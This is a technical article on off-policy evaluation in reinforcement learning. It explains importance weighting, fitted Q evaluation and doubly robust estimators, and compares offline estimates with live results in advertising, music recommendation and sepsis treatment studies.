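Importance sampling estimates a policy's value from the logged actions and rewards, and the probabilities that the logging policy and the evaluated policy gave to those actions. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Aihara and colleagues, 2021) notes that the estimate is right on average if the logging policy is known, but can vary widely when the two policies differ a lot.

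If the logging policy had sent only one reminder in a thousand in the evening, the weight of B would be 800. Nine logs out of ten would contain no evening reminder, and the estimate would be about 0.06. Most of the others would contain one, and if that user responded, the estimate would be about 8, although the true value cannot exceed 1. The average estimate over many such logs is correct, but an engineer with only one log could get an estimate that is far off.

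### Sequences of decisions

Most reinforcement learning systems make many decisions in a row. Under a policy π, the probability of a whole sequence τ of states and actions is

$$p_\pi(\tau)=d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ describes how the environment reacts. Nobody knows $P$ for real users. But it is the same under both policies, so it cancels when one divides $p_\pi(\tau)$ by $p_\mu(\tau)$, and so does $d_0$. What remains is a product of action probabilities:

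$$w_{0:H}=\prod_{t=0}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Multiplying the total reward of each logged sequence by this weight and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the target policy's value without a model of the environment.

Weighting increases the variance of the estimate. In the reminder example, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.9 × 0.222² + 0.1 × 8² = 6.44, so the effective sample size is again 100 / 6.44, or about 16. If the program sends a reminder on each of ten days and the days are independent, the average squared weight of a sequence is 6.44¹⁰, or about 120 million. A log of 120 million ten-day histories would therefore have an effective sample size of about one. The target policy would send all ten reminders in the evening in 11 per cent of histories, but the logging policy would do so in only one in ten billion.

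Logged data stays useful over more steps when the target policy is close to the logging policy. If the logging policy picks A 90 per cent of the time and the target policy picks it 85 per cent of the time, the average squared weight is 1.03 for one step, 1.3 for ten and about 15 for a hundred. Over enough steps, even this small difference makes the estimate too noisy to use. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) tested a new estimator on simulated running, hopping and walking tasks of 768 steps, over which the same difference at each step would give an average squared weight of about 1.4 billion.

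Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the effect of a long horizon from the effect of a large difference between the policies. Starting from a short task with similar policies, they found that lengthening the horizon made the estimates ten times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them a hundred times less accurate. Horizon length alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a log will be useful.

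Two changes to the formula reduce the variance. The first, *per-decision* weighting, uses the fact that an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. The weights of later actions average 1 whatever happened earlier, so they add only noise to an early reward and can be left out:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,w^{i}_{0:t}\,r^{i}_{t}$$

Per-decision weighting is also unbiased and needs the same data as ordinary importance sampling, plus the time at which each reward arrived. In the ten-day example, the average squared weight is 6.44 for the first day's reward but still 120 million for the last day's. Per-decision weighting therefore helps little with tasks that give a reward only at the end, such as winning a game.

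*Self-normalised* weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $G_i$ is the total discounted reward of sequence $i$. In the log of 100 reminders the weights happen to add up to exactly 100, so the estimate is again 0.46. By luck, another log might contain 13 evening reminders instead of 10. With the same response rates of 30 and 50 per cent, ordinary importance sampling would then give 0.58, but the self-normalised estimate would be 0.47. Its standard error in the original log is about 0.13, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary estimate.

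The self-normalised estimate is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the log grows. It always lies between the smallest and largest total reward in the log, so it cannot produce a response rate of 8, but this also makes failures harder to spot. If the log contains a single sequence, the weight cancels and the estimate is that sequence's reward, which reflects the logging policy more than the target. In a large log, the estimate is also close to a single sequence's reward if that sequence has nearly all the weight. Voloshin and colleagues nevertheless found that self-normalised weights were usually more accurate, and a version that normalises separately at each step tended to be the best of the four weighting methods they tried.

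### Learning the value from the records

*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids weights altogether. It estimates $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy from then on. The algorithm starts with $Q_0=0$ and repeats a regression. In round $k$, it computes for every logged step the target

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_{t+1})\,Q_{k-1}(s_{t+1},a')$$

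and then fits $Q_k$ to these targets by least squares:

$$Q_k=\arg\min_{Q}\sum_{i,t}\left(Q(s^i_t,a^i_t)-y^i_t\right)^2$$

After the first round, the function $Q$ estimates the immediate reward. Each later round adds the reward from one more step, so after ten rounds $Q$ covers ten steps. The estimated value of the policy is the average of $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_0)\,Q(s_0,a)$ over the starting states in the log.

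Fitted Q evaluation makes much better use of the logged data than importance sampling does. Suppose no user in the log received reminders on two evenings in a row. Importance sampling then has no logged history that matches a target policy of always sending reminders in the evening. But some users received a reminder on Monday evening, and others, who were in the same state as them by Tuesday, received one on Tuesday evening. Fitted Q evaluation can combine the two groups' histories, but only because it treats users in the same recorded state as interchangeable. If the first group is tired of reminders and the state does not include tiredness, the combined history is wrong.

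Fitted Q evaluation needs records of single steps and a family of functions to fit, such as linear functions or a neural network, but no logging probabilities. It estimates a value for every state and action as well as for the policy as a whole. Its main weakness is that the regression must also estimate values for actions that rarely appear in the log. If one of these estimates is too high, the next round of regression uses it as data, and the error spreads to earlier states.

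*Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how inaccurate these estimates can be. For each of 32 tasks, the researchers scored 20 policies with fitted Q evaluation and compared the scores with the rewards the policies actually collected. The correlation was negative in 15 tasks and averaged 0.01, so the scores were no help in choosing a policy. A penalty that discourages overestimates reduced the number of negative correlations to 4 and raised the average to 0.37, which is still too weak to rely on when choosing a policy for a product.

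Least-squares estimates are also unreliable when rewards include rare, extreme values. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tested rewards drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance. When a method estimated the whole distribution of total reward, its estimates of the mean stayed between −0.2 and 0.2 in all 400 trials, while a notable share of the least-squares estimates fell outside that range. Sales revenue and insurance losses may be heavy-tailed in this way, but clicks are not.

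Another option is to learn a simulator from the log and run the target policy in it. Voloshin and colleagues class both this and fitted Q evaluation as *direct methods* because they estimate the reward itself. They found that models of the next state were often more prone to small errors than models of the value.

### Correcting a model with weights

The *doubly robust* estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, with $\hat Q$ as the predicted reward and $\hat V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a)$, it is

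$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V(s_i)+w_i\left(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30 per cent response to morning reminders but predicts 60 per cent for evening reminders, when the rate in the log is 50 per cent. The model alone would estimate the target policy's value as 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54. The ten evening records contain 5 responses and the model predicted 6, so the correction is 8 × (5 − 6)/100 = −0.08, which brings the estimate back to 0.46.

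Suppose instead that the model is right but an engineer wrongly believes that the logging policy sent 20 per cent of reminders in the evening. Ordinary importance sampling would give 0.27. The doubly robust estimate would still be 0.46, because the model's errors average zero whatever weights multiply them. With both mistakes, the doubly robust estimate is 0.50. The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is correct if either the model or the weights are correct.

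For sequences, the formula adds up the corrections at every step:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V(s^i_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}w^i_{0:t}\left(r^i_t+\gamma\hat V(s^i_{t+1})-\hat Q(s^i_t,a^i_t)\right)\right]$$

The doubly robust estimator calculates a policy's value using everything that importance sampling needs plus a value model, usually from fitted Q evaluation. An accurate model reduces variance because the weights then multiply only small errors. But the estimator still uses the same long products of weights. Even a perfect model cannot predict which of several possible next states will occur, and the weights amplify this randomness. Saito and colleagues add that a doubly robust estimate with a bad reward model can have a larger error than importance weighting alone.

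Thomas and Brunskill (2016) proposed two refinements in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. Weighted doubly robust estimation normalises the weights, which reduces variance but introduces some bias. MAGIC blends estimates that use weighted corrections for the first part of a sequence and the model's predictions for the rest, choosing the mixture that minimises the estimated squared error. In their simulations, MAGIC's squared error was often orders of magnitude smaller than that of earlier methods.

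### Weighting by state visits

The products of weights become enormous because importance sampling compares entire histories. For a task without a fixed end, it is enough to know how often the target policy would be in each state and take each action. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be that share of its time, counting later steps less by the discount factor, and let $d^\mu(s,a)$ be the share of records in the log with that state and action. Then

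$$V(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\mu}\!\left[\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^\mu(s,a)}\;r\right]$$

Each record has one ratio, however long the history behind it. If earlier reminders do not affect a user's later state, each state occurs equally often under both policies, and each record's ratio reduces to the ratio for the current action. The average squared weight is then 6.44 instead of 120 million.

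Nobody observes $d^\pi$, so estimators infer it from a balance condition. This condition requires the target policy's visits to a state to equal the visits that start there plus those that arrive from other states.

$$d^\pi(s')=(1-\gamma)\,d_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, regardless of the action taken. The log contains examples of the transitions, and the algorithm searches for ratios that make the weighted records satisfy the balance condition.

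Such estimators need records of single steps, a sample of starting states and a way to tell which states are similar. Some also need the logging probabilities, but the variational power method, a baseline in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021), does not. Each estimator produces an estimated value and a set of weights that show which parts of the log the estimate relies on.

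Voloshin and colleagues found that an early method of this kind did much better than ordinary weighting on very long tasks with simple states. When the states were images, its results depended on the formula used to measure how similar two images are, and the team had no easy way to choose a good one. Like fitted Q evaluation, the approach relies on the recorded state to include everything that affects what happens next.

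### What the log must contain

*Coverage* is the extent to which a log contains the actions and situations that the target policy would produce. For importance sampling, the minimum requirement is that the logging policy gives some chance to every action that the target policy might take:

$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\;\Rightarrow\;\mu(a\mid s)>0$$

Suppose the logging policy sent all its reminders in the morning. The response rate to evening reminders could be anything from 0 to 1, so the true value of the target policy could be anything from 0.06 to 0.86. Ordinary importance sampling would give 0.06, which amounts to counting every evening reminder as a failure. Self-normalised weighting would give 0.30, which amounts to assuming that evening reminders have the same response rate as morning ones. A regression's estimate would depend on how its function extrapolates to evening reminders, since the log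 contains none.

The average weight can reveal missing coverage. It should be close to 1, but here it is 0.2 because 80 per cent of the target policy's behaviour is missing from the data. Normalising the weights hides this. The check is less useful for sequences, since even with full coverage the average of a few thousand very uneven weights is usually far below 1. Voloshin and colleagues note that engineers often cannot verify coverage, and Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, say that the coverage assumption does not hold in real systems.

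Many logs do not include the action probabilities, for example when the logged policy mixes machine learning with hand-written business rules (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021, *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*). Analysts can train a model to imitate the logged decisions and use its probabilities instead. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) does this, and mixes 5 per cent of uniformly random choice into the imitation. With four possible actions, for example, no estimated probability can then fall below 0.0125, which limits the weight for a single step to 80. The mixing also makes a treatment that no doctor ever gave appear to have been given rarely.

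Importance sampling can be more accurate with estimated logging probabilities than with the true ones. In the log with 13 evening reminders instead of 10, an analyst who estimated the logging policy from the counts would use 13 per cent instead of 10. The importance sampling estimate would then fall from 0.58 back to 0.46, because the estimated probabilities correct for the chance surplus of evening records. This works with two actions and one state, but Voloshin and colleagues found that with many states and little data, badly estimated probabilities made weighting and doubly robust methods less accurate than a simple direct method.

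A *hidden confounder* is something that influenced both the logged action and the reward but is missing from the log. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are strong and half are weak, and that 80 per cent of strong patients and 20 per cent of weak ones recover, whichever of two treatments they get. Doctors can see who is strong, but they don't record it. They give treatment B to 18 per cent of strong patients and 2 per cent of weak ones, and treatment A to the rest. In the log, 74 per cent of patients on B recover, compared with 47 per cent of those on A. For a policy that gives B to 80 per cent of patients at random and A to the others, every estimator described above predicts a recovery rate of about 69 per cent, although the true rate is 50 per cent.

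Neither more data nor several estimators will correct the bias from a variable missing from the records. The medical paper estimates the policy's value with a learned model, fitted Q evaluation, weighted importance sampling and weighted doubly robust estimation. Using four methods is sensible protection against the failure of one, but all four use the same records, so a missing variable could bias all the estimates in the same direction. It cannot do so through the choice of action if a program chose the action using only the recorded state and known randomness. This is a good reason to build some randomness into a logging policy and record it.

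### Confidence bounds

An operator deciding whether to release a policy usually wants to know how bad it could be. A lower confidence bound is a number that the true value exceeds with, say, 95 per cent probability. For independent weighted rewards between 0 and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality provides one:

$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V_{\text{IS}}-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta$$

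In the reminder example, $b$ is 8. With 100 records and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.46 − 0.98, which is below zero and therefore useless. With 10,000 records and the same estimate, the bound is 0.36, just above the old policy's 0.32. However, the largest possible weight over ten days is 8¹⁰, about a billion, and no realistic log would be large enough.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, deal with the huge weights by capping each weighted reward at a threshold. If rewards are never negative, capping can only lower the average. A lower bound on the capped average is therefore also a lower bound on the policy's value, and it no longer depends on the largest possible weight. They use a separate part of the data to choose a threshold low enough to limit the noise without discarding too much real reward.

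The bound still holds when the log is missing some actions, because those actions contribute nothing to the estimate. The bound is then cautious, perhaps so cautious that no new policy would pass. It requires correct logging probabilities and accounts only for sampling error, so a hidden confounder or a change in users since the log was made can still make it wrong.

Bootstrapping is less strict. The analyst draws sequences from the log at random with replacement, recomputes the estimate, repeats this many times and takes the range containing most of the results as the interval. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) tested this on simulated robots. Intervals from fitted Q evaluation and from learned models were substantially better than those from importance sampling. But with only ten sequences, the intervals from fitted Q evaluation were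 wide and still often missed the true value. Without a penalty on large parameters in the regression, some were so far off that they did not fit on the paper's plot. Resampling also cannot add actions missing from the log, so an interval can be narrow and far from the true value.

Some problems are too hard for any estimator, even under assumptions that seem generous. *What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that the value of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the state and action, and that the logged data cover all directions in feature space about as evenly as possible. It then constructs tasks with $H$ steps in which any method needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records to estimate the value of a given policy to within a constant error. With 20 features and ten steps, that is about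 ten billion records.

The reason is that a log can cover the features without covering the states. In the construction, the target policy reaches states that are missing from the log. Their features are combinations of features that do appear, so a regression can compute values for them, but each step backwards through the task multiplies the error. This is a worst-case result and does not mean that every long task is this hard. It does not apply if the log resembles what the target policy would do, or if every regression target in fitted Q evaluation is a weighted sum of the features. Engineers can seldom check the second condition on real data.

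### Which estimator wins

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, ranging from small graphs with four steps to the Atari driving game Enduro with a thousand steps. They obtained each target policy's true value by running it 10,000 times. They counted how often each estimator came within 10 per cent of the best one under the same conditions.

In a comparison by Voloshin and colleagues, no method was consistently best. MAGIC combined with fitted Q evaluation ranked first, but it was near the top in only 30.0 per cent of conditions. The figure was 23.7 per cent for fitted Q evaluation alone, 19.0 per cent for weighting by state visits, and 17.8 per cent for weighted doubly robust estimation. The best method based purely on action weights was near the top in 4.7 per cent of conditions.

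The best method depended on the conditions. Direct methods often beat doubly robust ones when there was little data, the logging and target policies were very different, or the environment was random. When the researchers hid part of the state, doubly robust methods were substantially better, because the weighted records could correct the model's unavoidable errors. Weighting methods did best on short tasks with similar policies. On Enduro, none of the direct methods convincingly beat averaging the logged rewards, which ignores the target policy.

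Fu and colleagues used simulated robots with continuous actions and evaluated between 10 and 96 target policies per task. They measured the error in the estimated values, how well the estimates ranked the policies, and how much reward an engineer would lose by picking the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one. One group of tasks had broad logs and target policies trained on those logs. The other had narrower logs, including data from human demonstrations and partly trained policies, and its target policies were trained separately.

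Learned models may work better on robots than they did for Voloshin and colleagues, who found them among the worst direct methods. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* used two of the same robots as Fu and colleagues. Learned models gave much better intervals than importance sampling there, although fitted Q evaluation seemed to suit the tasks even better. Predicting a robot's next joint angles from its current ones is easier than predicting a game's next image. Fu and colleagues also withheld the logging probabilities, so methods that use weights had to estimate them, which probably put those methods at a disadvantage.

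The choice of target policies also matters. For several robots, Fu and colleagues took policies from successive stages of a single training run, so they ranged from nearly random to expert. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used a more varied set, from two learning algorithms with different settings and four levels of added randomness. It also measured the risk of choosing bad policies along with good ones for a live test, which accuracy alone does not capture.

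All of these estimators except the simplest have settings to choose, such as the size of a network or the strength of a penalty. In ordinary machine learning, engineers choose settings by checking predictions against known answers, but an engineer with only a log would have to run the target policy to get those answers. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, for example, tuned the variational power method on one simple task using the true values, then kept the settings for all the others. Benchmark results may therefore be somewhat better than those a user would get on an unfamiliar system.

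Few real datasets let researchers check an estimate of a policy's value against its actual performance. Saito and colleagues provide one from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion shop. For seven days in November 2019, the site chose at random for each impression between two policies for recommending clothes. One picked items uniformly at random, and the other favoured items that had attracted clicks. Researchers can estimate the second policy's click rate from the first one's log and compare the estimate with the second policy's actual click rate. The dataset includes the action probabilities, which the team computed by simulating the policies from their stored parameters.

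In the campaign that covered all 80 items, users clicked on 0.35 per cent of random recommendations and 0.50 per cent of those chosen by the other policy. The random log has about 1.4 million records but fewer than 5,000 clicks, and a recommendation that the other policy would always make has a weight of 80, so estimates from the log can still have a noticeable error. The dataset treats each recommendation as a separate decision, with the assumption that a click depends only on the item and its position on the page. It is a realistic test of weighting over a single step, but it cannot show how the estimators behave over a long series of recommendations to the same person.

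Recent comparisons have focused more on choosing between policies than on estimating the value of one. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) used doubly robust estimates to decide whether a system that adapts to each person would beat a fixed assignment. In one simulated test, an action helped one group, made no difference to a second and harmed a third. The estimates clearly separated the adaptive policies from the fixed ones, but several adaptive policies had similar scores. The conditions were favourable because the logging policy chose each of two actions half the time, so no importance weight could exceed 2. Some of the policies would keep learning once deployed, and a single value estimated for a fixed rule does not capture that.

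Errors that two estimates share do not affect the comparison between them. If the users in a log happen to be unusually keen, the estimates for both policies will be too high, and the difference may still be about right. For two estimates,

$$\text{Var}(\hat V_A-\hat V_B)=\text{Var}(\hat V_A)+\text{Var}(\hat V_B)-2\,\text{Cov}(\hat V_A,\hat V_B)$$

and using the same records for both can make the last term large. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, demonstrated this in a simulation with two fairly similar policies. Comparing the average rewards of two separate groups of users picked the worse policy in 27.49 per cent of 10,000 trials. Importance sampling, using only records from one of the policies, picked it in 9.05 per cent, although its estimates of the individual values were less stable. The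 logging probabilities were known and the simulated users did not change, so this is close to the best case for logged data. In the reminder example, where the policies differ much more, the estimated advantage of the new policy is 0.14 with a standard error of 0.16.

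## How well offline estimates have predicted live results

One of the reward report's four questions is how far offline results support conclusions about the deployed system. The most direct evidence comes from policies that have both an offline estimate and a live result. The two can agree in sign (whether the new policy beats the old one), in ranking (which of several policies is best) or in size. Suppose two new policies have estimated gains of 10 and 6 per cent, and live tests find gains of 3 and 1 per cent. An engineer who used the estimates to choose which one to launch would have picked the better policy, but a finance department that had budgeted for a 10 per cent gain would get only 3 per cent.

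Most comparisons of offline estimates with live results come from recommendation and advertising, where companies regularly run live tests and can work out afterwards what an offline method would have predicted.

### Bonuses for watching advertisements

Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, offers users small bonuses for watching an advertisement to the end. A policy sets the amount before the company knows what the advertiser will pay. If the bonus is too low, users decline, and if it is too high, it costs more than the advertisement earns. Each offer also affects the next few, because users who have just accepted one are at first more willing to accept another, then tire. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports four successive live tests of such policies, each with more than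 10 million users per group.

The team then used logs from before each launch to compute what two offline methods, fitted Q evaluation and a "counterfactual evaluation scorer", would have predicted. The scorer uses three models trained on logged offers to predict whether a user accepts, whether the user watches to the end, and what the advertiser pays. The scorer takes real offers to users outside its training data, replaces each bonus with the amount the new policy would have offered, and adds up the predicted profit per user.

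| Change of policy | Live profit | Scorer | Fitted Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reinforcement learning replaces a one-step model | +7.7% | +9.0% | +9.5% |
| B: a second learning algorithm replaces the first | −0.9% (not significant) | −2.4% | −1.3% |
| C: the second algorithm, trained with a simulator, replaces the first | +8.0% | +8.2% | +3.6% |
| D: the second algorithm without the simulator replaces the version in C | −6.6% | −8.6% | negative |

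Both methods predicted the correct sign in all four tests, and each of the scorer's estimates was within about two percentage points of the live result. Fitted Q evaluation predicted less than half of the gain in test C.

Four tests are not much evidence, however. Test B found no significant difference, so there was no clear direction to predict, and random guessing would get the direction of the other three right one time in eight. The team had also lost the old policy from test A and had to use an imitation trained on its recorded decisions. The change in test D cost 6.6 per cent of profit. When the researchers scored all the policies on a single dataset, the scorer again separated the two policies from that test, at 7.9 and 2.1 per cent above the logged profit. Fitted Q evaluation put them at 8.4 and 8.0 per cent, which would have suggested that the change did little harm.

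The log also suited offline prediction because the system had varied its bonuses at random by up to 50 per cent in either direction, giving similar users different amounts. When the team trained a scorer only on amounts within 20 per cent of the usual bonus, its error in predicted revenue was 30 per cent inside that range and 99 per cent outside it. The scorer also assumes that each user receives the same number of offers under any policy, but in test D the new policy raised that number by 22 per cent. Zhao and colleagues describe the scorer as a tool for ranking policies before launch, not an unbiased estimator of live results. They add that its errors may coincide with those of the simulator used in training, since the two have similar inputs and targets.

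### Thirty-nine tests at Criteo

*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) compared four estimators with the results of 39 live tests at Criteo, an advertising company that chooses which products to show in banners. The tests covered a few hundred billion recommendations, and the outcome was a measure based on clicks.

A banner can show a huge number of product rankings, so importance weights vary enormously. All four estimators capped the weights at 100, but they differ in how they compensate for the weight the cap removes. For one test, the team calculated that keeping the noise tolerable required a cap below 100, while guaranteeing small bias required a cap above 10²³.

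| Estimator | Correlation with live gain | Predicted gains that were real | Real gains missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights only | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Normalised over all records | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Normalised within groups of similar cases | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Normalised for each case | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Capping reduces the weight of the recommendations that the new policy makes much more often than the old one. If the new policy is better, its advantage probably comes from those recommendations, so the capped estimate is too low. Gilotte and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to this underestimation, since most of the 39 tests with a clear result were improvements.

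Normalising over all records assumes that the part removed by the cap resembles the rest. An example from the paper shows how this goes wrong. Registered customers make up a tenth of the total and are worth 10 each under the old policy, while all others are worth 1, for an average of 1.9. The new policy raises the value of registered customers to 12, so the true average is 2.1. If capping removes 30 per cent of the weight for registered customers and none for the others, the normalised estimate is

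$$\frac{0.1\times0.7\times12+0.9\times1}{0.1\times0.7+0.9}\approx1.79$$

and the better policy looks worse than the old one. Normalising separately for the two groups gives 12 and 1, and hence the correct 2.1.

Even the best estimator had a correlation of only 0.49 with live results, so its estimates account for about a quarter of the variation in those results, although noise in the live tests also lowers the correlation. The estimator is more useful for screening changes before live testing, because it missed only about one in six real improvements. The team considers such misses much worse than false alarms, because a missed improvement never reaches users, while a false alarm leads to one unnecessary live test.

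The logs came from the control groups of the same live tests, so the estimates and the live results covered the same weeks. A real forecast, made before launch, would also have to account for changes in users and products.

### Playlists at Spotify

*Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (Gruson, Chandar and colleagues, 2019) compared live and offline rankings of 12 policies for recommending playlists at Spotify. Each policy served about 1 per cent of users in the summer of 2018. A recommendation succeeded if the user saw the playlist and streamed at least one track from it for 30 seconds. The best policy had a success rate 56 per cent above the baseline's.

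The best offline method, normalised importance weighting with weights capped at 100,000, correctly ordered 54 of the 66 pairs among the twelve policies, for a rank correlation of (54 − 12)/66 = 0.64. Eleven of those 54 pairs only show that the new policies beat the baseline. With a cap of 100 and no normalisation, the rank correlation fell to 0.33, and the policy ranked first was the fourth worst in the live test. Almost every difference between policies still appeared statistically significant, because the confidence intervals accounted for sampling noise but not for the bias from the cap.

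Completely random recommendations should avoid most of the bias, but they annoy users, so Spotify had only 6,285 sessions with them. Estimates from those sessions had a rank correlation of 0.39 with live results, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

Even the best method's estimates were far too high. It put the success rates of its top two policies at 2.7 and 2.6 times the baseline, but the live figures were 1.5 and 1.6. Gruson and colleagues conclude that offline evaluation can find good candidates for live testing. That seems right for their best settings, but they could identify those settings only because they already had the live results. They also note that their problem was fairly easy, with only about 200 playlists to choose from besides those the user had recently played.

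Airbnb uses a method that falls between offline evaluation and an A/B test. For each real search, it compares the results shown with those that another ranking program would have shown the same user. In *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025), the results of 30 evaluations with this method had a correlation of 0.65 with those of later A/B tests. The method worked poorly mainly when the rankings depended on real-time signals about the user, which were identical for both programs. Because it needs live traffic, though much less than an A/B test, its accuracy can't be used to judge how well estimates from logs alone predict live results.

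### Predicting old clicks

The Criteo and Spotify studies estimated what would happen under a new policy. Many offline tests of recommenders instead measure how well a program predicts users' past choices.

*Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (2014) found that recommending the most popular stories on a Swiss news site was the best strategy offline and the worst live. Programs that built a profile of each reader in real time raised the click rate by up to 35 per cent. Recommending popular stories probably did well offline because many readers find those stories anyway, so the recommendations match the logged clicks but add few new ones. *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics* (Maksai, Garcin and Faltings, 2015) tries to predict live performance by combining accuracy with other offline measures, such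 as how diverse and surprising the recommendations are.

Models with similar offline accuracy can also perform differently with real users. In a two-week test with millions of Spotify users, *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) compared a new model with the existing one, which had performed similarly on offline measures. With the new model, users streamed 0.75 per cent more tracks and skipped 0.61 per cent fewer. These gains are small but of the same order as those from the complete rebuild that had produced the existing model. A team that selected models by offline accuracy would have had no reason to test the new one. According to *Recommender Systems* (2023), academic research relies mainly on offline experiments, so many published improvements may not carry over to real users.

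### Treating sepsis

In medicine, a live test of a bad policy can kill people, so researchers rely much more on patient records. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, lowers blood pressure. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy learned from about 17,000 intensive care stays. Every four hours, the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of doses, and the reward depends on whether the patient is alive after 90 days. The team tested it on the records of about 79,000 stays at other hospitals. The policy's value, estimated by importance weighting, was higher than that of the doctors' treatment, and mortality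 was lowest among patients whose doses had matched the policy's recommendations.

The finding about matching doses is weaker than it sounds, because doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients. Suppose a policy recommended no vasopressors for anyone. Patients whose treatment matched it would mostly survive because they were less ill, while those given the highest doses would be in the deepest shock and die most often. The policy would appear to save lives, although following it would be disastrous.

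Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used sepsis to illustrate the problem of hidden confounders, such as signs of severity missing from the records. They also warned that a weighted estimate can depend on very few patients. If doctors had a 30 per cent chance of choosing the recommended dose at each step, independent of the other steps, fewer than one of 79,000 stays would on average match the policy for ten steps in a row. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined what Komorowski's policy would recommend for individual patients. This is a sensible check because a doctor may recognise a dangerous recommendation that an average conceals.

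In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, known as the OVISS study, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving another vasopressor. Their learned rule would give it to 87 per cent of patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31 per cent. When the treatment agreed with the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were about 19 per cent lower after adjustment for other differences. Evaluating one yes-or-no decision requires much less data than evaluating 25 dose combinations, so this estimate is probably less fragile. It is still an association in old records, and the rule would treat more than half of the patients differently than their doctors did.

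Neither study treated patients according to the policy's recommendations. Even a perfect estimate from records would apply only if doctors followed the policy exactly and hospitals otherwise worked as they did when the data were recorded. But doctors would override some recommendations and perhaps trust others too readily. To measure the benefit to patients, researchers would have to randomly assign patients or wards to care with or without the recommendations.

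### Choosing the best of many candidates

Komorowski and colleagues trained 500 candidate models and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. Choosing a model this way introduces error even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose that 20 policies are equally good, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.02. Some policies look better than they are by luck, and the engineer picks the luckiest. For $k$ policies with true value $V$ and standard error σ,

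$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat V_i\right]-V = m_k\,\sigma$$

where $m_k$ is the average value of the largest of $k$ standard normal errors. For 20 policies $m_k$ is 1.87, so the winner looks about 0.037 better than it is. For 5 policies the excess is 0.023 and for 200 it is 0.055. Gruson and colleagues give 200 a week as the number of ideas they can try offline, against five in live tests.

Estimates from the same log share some of their errors, which reduces the excess due to selection. If the errors have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so at ρ = 0.75 it is half as large as it would be with independent errors.

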